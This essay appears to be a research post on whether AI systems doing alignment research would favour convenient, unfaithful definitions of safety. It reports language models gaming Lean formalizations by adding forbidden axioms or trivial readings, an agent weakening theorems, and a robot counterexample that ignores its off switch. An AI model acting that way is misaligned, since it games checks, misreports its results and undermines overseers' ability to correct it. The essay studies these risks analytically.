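If each concept had only one good definition, reviewers might learn to recognise it. The Simple Alignment Solution Assumption is the hypothesis that this holds for many problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. One of these problems is corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. According to the hypothesis, the solutions are mathematical structures as simple as expected utility maximization, the rule of choosing the action with the best average outcome. Theorems would determine each solution almost uniquely, and experts could recognise it after a few days' work, even if finding it had taken far longer.

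If this is true, a convenient definition would look clumsy beside the right one, and reviewers might approve far fewer than the 20% in the example. But they would still need to see the right one to make the comparison, and a system that had learned to propose only convenient definitions would never show it to them.

The best precedent is the definition of computability. In the 1920s logicians had a class of functions called primitive recursive, which covers every program whose loops have a length fixed in advance. Wilhelm Ackermann then described a function outside this class that anyone could compute with enough patience. In the 1930s Alonzo Church worked with a definition based on rules for rewriting expressions, Kurt Gödel with one based on systems of equations, and Alan Turing with one based on a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Logicians soon proved that these very different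 definitions pick out exactly the same functions.

Church and Turing resisted a convenient definition while under pressure to prove something. They wanted a definition of "algorithm" so that they could prove that no algorithm can decide every question in formal logic. A narrower definition could only have made the proof easier, by leaving fewer algorithms to rule out. They used a broad one, and their theorem matters because the definition is broad.

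The agreement impressed logicians because the three definitions started from such different ideas. Ten copies of one AI system might agree on a definition only because they have the same weights and training data, which is also why Bowkis and colleagues expect the copies to share mistakes.

Definitions of fairness, by contrast, can conflict. Suppose a program predicts which defendants will reoffend. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 will. The program flags 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. By those two standards it treats the groups equally. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not have reoffended, or 20%, and 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. The program is therefore unfair if fairness means an equal rate of wrongful flags. No useful program can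 meet all three standards if the groups reoffend at different rates and it sometimes flags people wrongly.

Existing proofs show that these definitions conflict, so more proofs won't make them converge. Because each captures something people mean by "fair", an AI researcher could choose whichever suited its theorem and reasonably defend the choice.

Safety probably includes concepts of both kinds. Whether a robot stops when someone presses its button is a fairly definite question, and careful people might well settle on one definition after considering enough strange cases. Acting in people's interests seems closer to fairness. Computability was also easier to define because anyone could test a proposed definition against known algorithms, and people rarely disagreed about whether something was an algorithm.

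### What formal methods can evaluate

Reviewers may be good enough at telling better research from worse even when there is no unique right answer. Carlsmith asks which kinds of alignment research people could evaluate well enough to automate in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He groups mathematics with empirical sciences such as biology and physics, where experts have made clear progress and often agree. He credits this success to experiments and formal methods. He notes that people have been fairly good at judging whether mathematics is correct, even without a proof assistant. He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want to automate other sciences will face many of the same evaluation problems.

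Carlsmith is less hopeful about what he calls conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods help much and people can only think and argue. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, and he includes work that formalizes concepts such as agency. He defines the category by how people evaluate the work, not by the kind of thinking that produced it, so it excludes Einstein's relativity, a great conceptual advance that experiments and mathematics could test. Disagreements last much longer in conceptual research. Philosophers often agree about which work is good but not about the answers, and Carlsmith still counts that as a reason for pessimism.

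A theorem about a newly defined kind of safety is partly mathematics and partly conceptual research. People have a good record of checking proofs, but that record is weak evidence of how well they would judge the definition.

In a comment on *can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual insight. The reader had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. The reader attributed the discrepancy to a mistaken assumption about what one of the experiments was measuring. Carlsmith replied that researchers could probably test that explanation once somebody had suggested it.

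The reader wasn't satisfied, because people can usually verify an AI model's claim that a paper is missing something but have nothing to verify in its verdict that the paper looks good. Carlsmith answered that getting an AI system to offer all its useful suggestions is a problem in other fields too, and the reader roughly agreed. This reply is persuasive on whether alignment research is unusually hard to automate, but it is less reassuring about definitions, because the difficulty remains even if every field shares it.

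The same asymmetry applies to the robot. If a reviewer points out that, under the definition, a robot that fights people off counts as shutdown-safe, anyone can confirm the problem. If a reviewer finds no fault, it may have searched thoroughly or barely looked. Carlsmith's essay suggests planting subtle mistakes in conceptual work, finding people who can't detect them, and testing whether AI assistance improves their judgment. Because researchers would know what the mistakes were, they could tell when a reviewer wrongly approved the work. The method could show how often reviewers miss familiar kinds of convenient definition, but not kinds that nobody has thought to plant.

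Another commenter said that bad ideas last longer in philosophy than in science because scientists with good judgment can keep collecting evidence until the doubters give in, while philosophers usually have no such evidence to collect. A theorem about a real machine does eventually get tested, since people will notice if a "shutdown-safe" robot ignores its button, but someone may have relied on the theorem by then.

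### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

An AI that does research might become a good judge of definitions even if nobody could train it on them directly. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog supports this idea with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured a general ability to reason, which people later applied to philosophy, even though it never rewarded them for correct philosophical beliefs. Training on proofs could similarly produce a general ability that the AI could apply to definitions.

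Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60%, and thinks it unclear whether superintelligence would bring philosophical ability with it. One of their worries is that reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system with the wrong starting points would stay wrong. Definitions are especially exposed to this problem, because the theorems about a bad definition of safety can all be consistent with one another without making the definition any better.

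The post also describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the best one the uncheckable questions. Bentham's Bulldog would also look for agreement between different models, which is better evidence than agreement between copies of the same model.

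Developers could test skill at definition more directly by keeping a concept that mathematicians have already settled, such as computability, out of the training data and asking each system to define it. The system that came closest to the accepted definition would have shown some skill at defining concepts, not only at proof. But settled concepts are the ones that turned out to have good definitions, so a system that recovered Turing's definition might still define "safe" badly. As Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, good ways of reasoning about checkable questions may not be good ways of reasoning about questions that can't be checked.

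Their case rests on analogy and argument, not on an experiment. Even if the ability did carry over, a system could know exactly what "shutdown-safe" ought to mean and still propose a weaker definition if training had rewarded it for accepted theorems. Shulman's plan partly avoids this problem because it selects systems for giving accurate answers rather than for producing theorems. A better prover also finds more proofs for faithful definitions, which makes it easier for reviewers to stop the drift toward convenient ones.

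### Rewarding fruitful definitions

Developers could also reward definitions for being fruitful, which was one of Carnap's requirements. An obvious measure is how often an idea helps to prove or disprove other statements. The rule that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) would score well by that measure, but the assumption that 1 = 2 would score far better, because anything follows from a contradiction. Developers could require consistency, but a consistent definition that makes many theorems easy would still score highly.

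Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, used automated search to look for a better measure. Their agent starts with a few definitions and builds new ones by fixed rules, such as negating a definition or fixing the value of one variable. It uses a short program to score each result and decide what to develop next. A language model writes new versions of this program, and the search favours versions that lead the agent to more of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook. Starting from basic arithmetic, the agent found about 24 of these per one-minute run on average with the best learned programs, compared with about 4 with random choices and about 9 with the best hand-written measure. It rediscovered powers and prime numbers.

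So a system can learn to look for definitions that mathematicians have found worthwhile. But in this experiment the textbook supplied the right answers, and no textbook exists for a new concept. The learned measures also overrated the concept "equals", and the agent went on to produce many redundant or vacuous statements. Applicability, one of the older measures the team tested, is more obviously flawed. It scores a definition by the share of known cases that satisfy it, so a definition of "safe" that applied to every robot would get the highest possible score.

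Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, drew on mathematicians' choices in their own work rather than on a textbook. Contributors to Mathlib, Lean's main library, list the main results of each file. Gangloff fitted a statistical model to features of the theorems and their proofs, and it ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same field in 78% of pairs. Across several kinds of selection, mathematicians tended to prefer theorems whose proofs were long relative to the statement and rested on a long chain of earlier results. At least until the system learned to pad its proofs, a reward based on these preferences would discourage the most trivial convenient definitions, because a two-line proof that the robot is shutdown-safe would score badly.

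The weights the model had learned from theorems hardly carried over to definitions. When Gangloff used them to pick out the main definitions in Mathlib, they were right in 52% of pairs, where guessing would be right in 50%. A model fitted to definitions reached 68%, mostly based on how much later work had used them, and a language model acting as judge reached only 55%. Features of a definition's form also didn't improve a forecast of which of 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 would be the most used later, once the forecast included how much people already used them.

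The measure was also poor at distinguishing between similar theorems. Gangloff had a language model write variants of about 1,500 theorems, some weaker or more specialised than the original, and kept the variants that an automated prover could prove. Without clues from the surrounding text, the measure identified the original in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. When fitted without weakened variants, it rated the original above a weakened version in only 55% of pairs. Replacing "shuts down" with "eventually shuts down" is a similar weakening, so a reward for interestingness would do little to prevent it.

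Gangloff suggests that a system exploring mathematics should test each new definition by building theorems on it before deciding whether to keep it. Whether this would favour faithful definitions depends on who uses them. Mathlib's contributors usually adopt a definition because they need the concept for other work, so they have reason to complain if it means the wrong thing. If an AI system's own theorems count as use, a convenient definition regains the advantage because it makes the next theorem easy too. It would do worse among people who needed the robot to stop. An engineer who relied on the shutdown theorem to decide where people could safely stand would soon discover that the robot finishes its delivery before shutting down.

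## Whether the search for proofs improves or distorts definitions among human researchers

Human researchers are also rewarded for proving theorems and winning reviewers' approval, and they often write their own definitions. Their record shows how definitions turn out under these incentives and what happens when one is found to be wrong.

### Euler's formula and the picture frame

A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces: four on the front, four on the back, four around the outside and four around the hole. Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, fails for this frame because 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, used such cases to study what mathematicians do when they face a counterexample to a theorem they think they have proved. He wrote it as a classroom dialogue, with the real history in the footnotes.

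The class discusses a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811. We imagine a hollow solid made of thin rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. Removing the face lowers F by one, so V − E + F should now be 1. We then draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the sum unchanged. Next we remove the triangles one by one from the outside. Each step removes either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face, so the sum still doesn't change. The last triangle has three vertices, three edges and one face, so the sum is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

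A pupil called Delta protects the theorem by redefining "polyhedron" whenever someone produces a counterexample, a habit that Lakatos calls monster-barring. To exclude the picture frame, Delta requires every point in space to lie on a plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. Any plane through a point in the hole gives two separate cross-sections, so the frame no longer counts as a polyhedron. Ernest de Jonquières proposed this condition in 1890, almost 80 years after Simon Lhuilier had published the counterexample. Lakatos notes that it also excludes some solids with no hole. Another pupil suggests, as a joke, defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. Richard Baltzer had seriously suggested a similar definition in 1860.

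A more cautious pupil claims the formula only for convex solids. That claim is true, but it leaves out many other solids that satisfy the formula. The teacher in *Proofs and Refutations (II)* objects that it also ignores the proof, and asks which step fails for the frame. The stretching step fails, because the frame inflates into a ring rather than a ball and so won't lie flat with one face removed. The teacher therefore rejects the original claim as false and restricts the formula to "simple" polyhedra, those that can be stretched flat after losing a face.

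A pupil soon refutes this version too. A small cube sitting on a larger one is simple, but its count is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The diagonal step fails because the exposed top of the larger cube is a ring-shaped face, and one cut across a ring doesn't divide it in two. The teacher adds the condition that a diagonal must always split a face. This condition also rules out a version of the picture frame whose front and back are each a single ring, without joints at the corners. Its count is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so it satisfies the formula although the proof fails for it, and someone who checked only the numbers would take it as confirmation.

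### Telling a repair from an evasion

Delta and the teacher both exclude the picture frame. But "simple" describes what Cauchy's proof needs, so it would have excluded the frame even if nobody had thought of frames. De Jonquières's condition has no role in the proof. An AI researcher could check whether a proof uses a condition by deleting the condition in Lean and seeing whether the proof still compiles.

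Another sign, which takes longer to appear, is whether the new concept turns up in the proofs of other theorems and whether the old counterexamples open a new subject. *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009) quotes this advice from Lakatos's later work. The counterexamples about polyhedra did open a new subject. Mathematicians came to treat V − E + F as a measure of shape, which is 2 for a surface that inflates into a ball, 0 for one with a single tunnel and −2 for one with two. The idea grew into homology, a part of topology that an AI system has since rediscovered starting from polyhedra. The post also warns that some recent work on mathematical concepts doesn't fit Lakatos's pattern.

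A condition taken directly from a proof can still make the theorem useless. After several repairs to the last step of Cauchy's proof, one pupil sarcastically agrees that if we remove triangles in such a way that the sum doesn't alter, then the sum doesn't alter. The warehouse robot example shows a more serious problem. If the robot's designers follow the teacher's advice and turn the failed step of the shutdown proof into a condition, they get the convenient assumption that operators press the button only while the robot is idle.

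Topologists could set the picture frame aside because nobody was relying on it to satisfy Euler's formula. People near the robot, however, rely on it to shut down in exactly the case that the new condition excludes. Someone checking a safety theorem therefore has to ask both whether the proof needs a condition and who is relying on the excluded cases. It also helps to keep the condition in the name, as "simple polyhedra" does. "Shutdown-safe when nobody presses the button during a delivery" would mislead far fewer people than "shutdown-safe".

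Some critics of Euler's formula also looked beyond the existing definitions. Lhuilier found the hollow cube, a counterexample to the formula, when he noticed one crystal enclosed in another in a friend's collection. Even so, mathematicians in 1890 were still defining polyhedra to exclude counterexamples.

### Security proofs and the attacks they missed

Cryptographers have a harsher source of counterexamples, because people attack their systems. A security definition specifies an attacker's goal, how the attacker can interact with the system and how much computing power the attacker has. The proof is usually a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attacker into a method for solving a problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring large numbers. If the problem really is hard, no attacker of that kind can succeed. The proof doesn't cover attackers who can do something the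 definition left out.

Some early definitions of secure encryption were very easy to satisfy. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) describes one that required only that an attacker could not work out the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets this requirement. Another required that nobody could recover the whole message, which allows a scheme to encrypt the second half and leave the first half readable. According to Goldreich, researchers proved that their schemes met definitions like these, and attackers later broke the schemes. The computer scientist Richard Lipton tells a similar story in *breaking provably secure systems* (2010). A colleague had a formula meant to express that his operating system leaked no information. Lipton showed him that it was a theorem of set theory, true of every function. The colleague wasn't embarrassed,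 and said his team would have to find another formula to prove.

Subtler gaps can last for years. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (2002), Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre found a weakness in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. They proposed several fixes and proved the fixed versions secure. Seven years later, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson described an attack that also worked against one of the versions proved secure in 2002.

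The attack exploits SSH's encryption of the length of each message. A server has to decrypt the length to know where the message ends, and only then can it check for tampering. The attacker captures a block of someone's encrypted data, sends it as the start of a new message and adds more data a little at a time. The server treats the captured block as a length, and the point at which it reports an error reveals that length, which gives the attacker 32 bits of the original text. Against the most widely used software, this succeeded only about once in 260,000 attempts, but according to the proof the chance should have been much lower. The earlier security model did not let the attacker learn which kind of error had occurred, and it did not cover messages that arrive in pieces.

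Two of the three people who had exposed the gap, Paterson and Watson, then wrote a definition that covered such attacks and proved that another version of SSH met it (*Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, 2010). In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues corrected and extended a later definition and used it to prove three newer versions secure. They also found that software patched against the 2009 attack was open to a related one, which measured time instead of counting data.

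### What cryptographers concluded

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, collect many failures of this kind. They describe a cycle in TLS, which protects web traffic. Researchers proved a simplified protocol secure, attackers used a detail the proof had left out, and designers produced a new version and a new proof, which failed in the same way. A 2009 proof for Bluetooth pairing treated points on a curve as indivisible objects, while real devices checked only one of each point's two coordinates. An attack published nine years later changed the other coordinate and succeeded one time in four. A definition can also go out of date. The standard definition of a secure digital signature, from 1984, doesn't stop someone from creating a key that makes another person's signature look like their own. This hardly mattered until people began to use signatures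 for things like online lotteries, where the owner of a signature can claim a prize.

Koblitz and Menezes also think that researchers have too little reason to look for some faults. Many proofs assume that some problem is hard, though nobody has studied it except for that proof, and sometimes the assumption does little more than restate the security claim. A researcher who solves the problem may get little credit, because the designers can point out that the protocol remains unbroken and publish a new proof with a slightly different assumption.

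Their original critique, *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography, and it drew angry replies. Goldreich answered that the failures came from bad definitions and that blaming the proofs made no sense. He wanted researchers to settle a definition first and only then design a system to meet it. He thought cryptography needed this discipline more than other fields do, because attackers behave in ways that designers don't expect. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in his *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, conceded that cryptographers had sometimes modelled attacks badly, but argued that precise definitions and proofs are the only systematic way to improve. Katz (2007), in *The Koblitz Controversy*, rejected the critics' conclusions and tone but granted that the earlier papers made some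 valid points.

Neither side shows whether proofs have made systems safer overall. Koblitz and Menezes list failures without showing how many proofs held up. Goldreich asserts that schemes built on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with definitions and proofs, but gives no figures. The two sides are closer on definitions than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that a proof can rule out whole classes of attack, and that an obstacle in a proof can point to a real weakness. They add that designers who change a protocol to make a proof work sometimes create new weaknesses. Goldreich wanted to abolish the random oracle model, a popular simplification in which a proof treats a scrambling function's outputs as perfectly random. He thought the model was a useful sanity check that many people had come to mistake for real security.

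The proofs helped to improve definitions in this field mainly because other people kept trying to break schemes that had been proved secure. They could publish working attacks, which are hard to dismiss. Nothing in the record shows that Bellare and colleagues left out fragmented messages to make their proof easier. According to Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, no model of this type of encryption at the time included them.

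### A robot that lets people switch it off

Theories about the safety of future AI systems have had fewer such tests. One of the best-known results comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure of U. In the version in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Nature picks U at the start and only the human knows its value.

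A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so on average

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of the better option between acting at once and switching off. If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Suppose it believes that finishing a delivery has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50, because someone may be in the way. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the human prevents the accident.

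Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 5e, or 9 − 14e, and the robot should wait only if e is below about 36%. A robot that puts the chance of an accident at 1% should wait only if e is below about 5%. If it is certain that the delivery is good, any chance of human error is a reason to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger, which probably shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is

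σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is less certain and when the human's choices follow U more closely.

### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds a counterexample from a single programming error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its value is either 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1. The robot doesn't know θ, but learns about it from what the human tells it to do. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe action's, so this robot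 takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ. The human loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1. That is an average loss of 2.5, and since no game can yield more than 2, the human expects to lose overall.

An off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but shutting down isn't best under any value of θ it considers possible. It also assumes that people occasionally give a wrong instruction at random, so it can treat a shutdown command as one of these mistakes.

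Carey then tries several remedies. If the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the command, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid the states in which the shutdown button works will do so. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down, so it achieves nothing. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button carries a slight penalty, but fails if avoiding it brings a slight gain. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for people to verify and works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. He also notes that the faulty systems don't meet conditions for corrigibility that other researchers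 had already set out.

The numbers are invented, so they are no evidence of how often such errors would occur, but they do illustrate how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. The mathematics takes one line once we assume that the robot wants what the human wants, that the human knows what is good and acts on it, and that the robot's uncertainty is accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another assumption, that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had a different source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide for itself.

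Carey objects that the robot's model of what people value is likely to be wrong just when they need the shutdown button. People want the button in case everything else has gone wrong, including that model.

The off-switch theorem is still a poor example of a convenient definition. It replaced a vague argument about whether machines would resist shutdown with a claim whose conditions anyone could examine, and Carey found the weakness by relaxing one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still states the theorem's assumptions about the human, the robot's uncertainty and other sources of information when it cites the result, and it adds Carey's objection. But a reader who remembers only that uncertain robots accept correction will believe more than the theorem proves.

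### How an AI researcher's situation differs

All of these cases are well known because somebody found a fault. Definitions whose faults went unnoticed, or that were abandoned without comment, are missing from the record. A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a similar problem in response to Altair's *Agent foundations*, which argues that researchers can find the right mathematical concepts for powerful AI agents without experiments, much as Turing did for computation. The commenter said that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Another pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too. The human record is therefore better evidence of how people repair definitions than of how often they get them right.

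AI researchers differ from human ones most clearly in speed and volume, as OpenAI's mass release of papers and Axiom's 24-day formalization show. It took seven years for someone to publish the attack on the proved version of SSH, and nine for the attack on Bluetooth pairing. If people remain the main critics, unfaithful definitions could accumulate much faster than anyone refutes them. AI critics might keep up, and the automated provers that test *Formal Conjectures* already expose many faulty statements. But AI critics would still need something to test a new definition against, such as the crystals Lhuilier had.

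Copies of an AI model share their training, but how this affects their definitions is less certain. The copies may share mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, but human experts also shared one when all their models of encryption ignored messages that arrive in pieces. In that case, a few of their colleagues studied the software itself. We would need to measure whether copies of a model produce fewer such dissenters than a human field does, because we can't infer it from their shared weights.

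An AI system also has no career in the usual sense. In the training methods described earlier, it receives a score soon after it produces a proof or a plan, so a refutation seven years later does not affect it unless developers use that refutation in training. However, the human cases only modestly support the idea that reputation keeps authors honest about definitions. Lipton's colleague shrugged off a meaningless formula, and de Jonquières defended Euler's formula with one redefinition after another. Reputation seems to have given critics a stronger incentive, since Albrecht, Paterson and Watson could build on their attack and Carey could publish a counterexample. Developers could give AI systems a similar incentive by rewarding them for refuting definitions as well as for proving theorems.

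## Whether AI models choose easier definitions when they can

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, published by Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut in April 2026, is the most direct test so far. They gave 303 logic problems in English to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1. Each problem has premises and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the premises prove the conclusion, disprove it or leave it uncertain. A simple problem might have the premises that the cat is blue and that anyone blue is nice, and the conclusion that the cat is nice. The model invents Lean terms for the cat, "blue" and "nice", writes the premises as axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, and tries to prove the theorem or its negation. It gets up to three attempts and sees Lean's error messages after each failure.

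Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a model can prove any conclusion by adding the right axiom. Doing this when the premises don't support the conclusion would be formalization gaming.

### One pass or two stages

In the one-pass design, the model writes the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. The researchers varied the pressure on it. In the baseline condition, the model chose its own answer. In the directed condition, they told it which answer to prove, running each problem once with "true" and once with "false", but allowed it to report failure. The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation of the premises might not be enough, and left out the worked example of a model reporting failure.

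In the two-stage design, the model first writes the axioms and the theorem, without a proof. The researchers then return these with the original English and tell the model to add a proof without changing anything else.

The researchers looked for three warning signs of an unfaithful formalization: Lean accepted a proof of a wrong answer, the model proved a conclusion true in one run and false in another, or the model changed its axioms between the two stages. Faithful axioms allow a conclusion to be proved both true and false only if the premises contradict each other. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the flagged cases, and the researchers also checked a sample of correct answers for unfaithful axioms.

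### Models that gave up

In the one-pass design, 87% to 99% of the models' code compiled, and the researchers found no systematic gaming. The models usually reported when they had no proof. In the baseline condition, they answered "uncertain" on 27% to 43% of the problems, and their true-or-false answers were correct 94% to 98% of the time.

The directed runs are more revealing because in many of them the task was impossible. In the larger problem set, the researchers asked GPT-5 to prove a wrong answer in 816 runs, counting both directions and three repetitions. It produced a proof that compiled in 40 of those runs, or about 5%. With the nudge, the number rose to 59, or about 7%.

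Even among the 124 wrong answers that the judge classified from the one-pass runs, 95 rested on faithful formalizations. Some of the problems were faulty. For example, one had contradictory premises, that James works in the lab and that he does not. The nudge may have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 wrong answers in the nudged condition rested on unfaithful formalizations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions. Only two of the 29 unfaithful formalizations assumed the conclusion outright. More often, the model added common knowledge that the premises didn't state.

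### Extra axioms and a trivial theorem

GPT-5 behaved differently in the two-stage design. Although it was instructed not to change the axioms, it added new ones in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%. Two of these runs were on faulty problems. In 59 of the other 105, GPT-5 stated the conclusion as an axiom. In 12 more, it added an axiom that contradicted the others, which makes any statement provable.

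These additions seem to have been a last resort. On most of the affected problems, GPT-5 added axioms in only some of its three runs. The runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the rest, which suggests that GPT-5 tried an honest proof first. The design may have encouraged the additions, because a model that found a mistake in its axioms during the second stage had no permitted way to fix it. The additions were easy to catch by comparing the two files.

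DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms. Its mistakes came earlier, when it translated the premises, and comparing the two stages could not reveal them. In case 177, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A faithful proof needs a rule that medals won where an event is held are medals won at that event. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that reading the premise as a statement about the Olympics "would make the theorem trivial", but then used that reading. This made the axiom and the theorem identical, so Lean accepted the proof, and the judge missed the problem.

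GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully and couldn't derive the conclusion. It added the conclusion as an axiom and got a proof to compile, but answered "uncertain", acknowledging that the axiom was not legitimate. The answer in the key is "true", so a reward for correct answers would have reinforced DeepSeek-R1's convenient reading but not GPT-5's honest answer.

The judge also missed a case in which DeepSeek-R1 formalized "a design by Max", in the conclusion, as a design that Max adores. The substitution was explicit in the model's reasoning. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six errors of this kind that it had missed, as well as some false alarms.

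### What the logic problems leave open

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are both from 2025, and much stronger models now exist. The task also gave them little freedom in choosing definitions. They had to invent terms such as "blue", but the premises determined how those terms were related, and a reader could check each axiom against an English sentence. An AI system that has to define "safe" in its own research has no such list of sentences to translate. Failure was also a normal answer in this test, and the models got no reward for finishing a proof.

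The most important limitation is that nobody trained the models on the results, and drift toward convenient definitions depends on training. GPT-5 made additions in 12% of two-stage runs, which would be a substantial starting point for training, while the few percent in the one-pass design would be a small one. We can't infer from either number what several rounds of reward would do.

### A textbook with weaker theorems

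*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to research. A coding agent, built mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, translated a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations into Lean. Lean's main library covers almost none of this subject, so the agent had to develop much of the theory itself. It fully formalized 84 of the book's 175 statements.

An AI judge then compared 95 Lean statements with the textbook originals, checking whether each version implied the other. It counted a Lean statement as divergent if it didn't imply the original, and 42% diverged. The judge also checked statements from two other teams' systems, which had translated different mathematics, and found that 25% and 18% diverged. For the system with the 25% rate, however, it mostly compared Lean code with the system's own description of that code.

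Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the judge's verdicts on their own agent. They agreed with all ten "faithful or stronger" verdicts and eight of the ten "divergent" ones. If that error rate held throughout, the agent's true divergence rate would be about 34% rather than 42%. Twenty verdicts are too few for a precise estimate, but a second method gave a similar rate of 40%. In that method, one model translated the Lean code back into English without seeing the book, and another compared the translation with the original.

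Many of the departures resemble the ways of making a robot "shutdown-safe". The agent added assumptions to several theorems, such as a bound on the size of a matrix or the existence of its inverse. One definition in the book introduces three related quantities, but the Lean version defined only one of them. The clearest case is a theorem about square matrices of every size n. The agent proved seven theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7, but no finite list of cases can establish the general claim. Proving small cases is sensible when the general proof is out of reach, but the result should be labeled as covering only those cases.

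The agent had an incentive to weaken its statements even though nobody was training it. It started by stating each theorem in full with a placeholder for the proof. The system that ran it restricted increases in the number of placeholders, and an AI evaluator scored its progress. The agent could therefore remove a placeholder by replacing a faithful theorem it had not proved with a weaker one it could prove. But Meek and colleagues did not test whether this incentive caused the departures. An agent that defines one quantity out of three may just have left its work incomplete, and nobody compared how hard the faithful and unfaithful versions were to prove.

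They suggest that the differences between the three systems reflect how well Lean's library covers each subject. The system with the lowest rate worked on algebraic combinatorics, where the library has far more to build on. The systems differed in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, the risk of convenient definitions would be particularly high for a newly defined kind of safety, because no library would contain it.

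### Training runs that reward invented problems

A few teams have trained systems that choose their own theorem statements. The statements are practice for a prover, not research, but the results show how rewards change which statements a system chooses.

In Bailey, Wen and colleagues' *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model called the conjecturer writes Lean statements and another, the solver, tries to prove each of them eight times. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the conjecturer earns

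1 − s,

so a statement that the solver proves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. A statement earns nothing if every attempt fails or if it is among the easiest 30% of the batch.

When the team used only this reward, the conjecturer drifted towards long statements that joined many claims with "or". Nearly all of its statements eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the problems they were supposed to help solve. The statements' conclusions also grew to almost ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these statements but learned less from them than from simpler ones.

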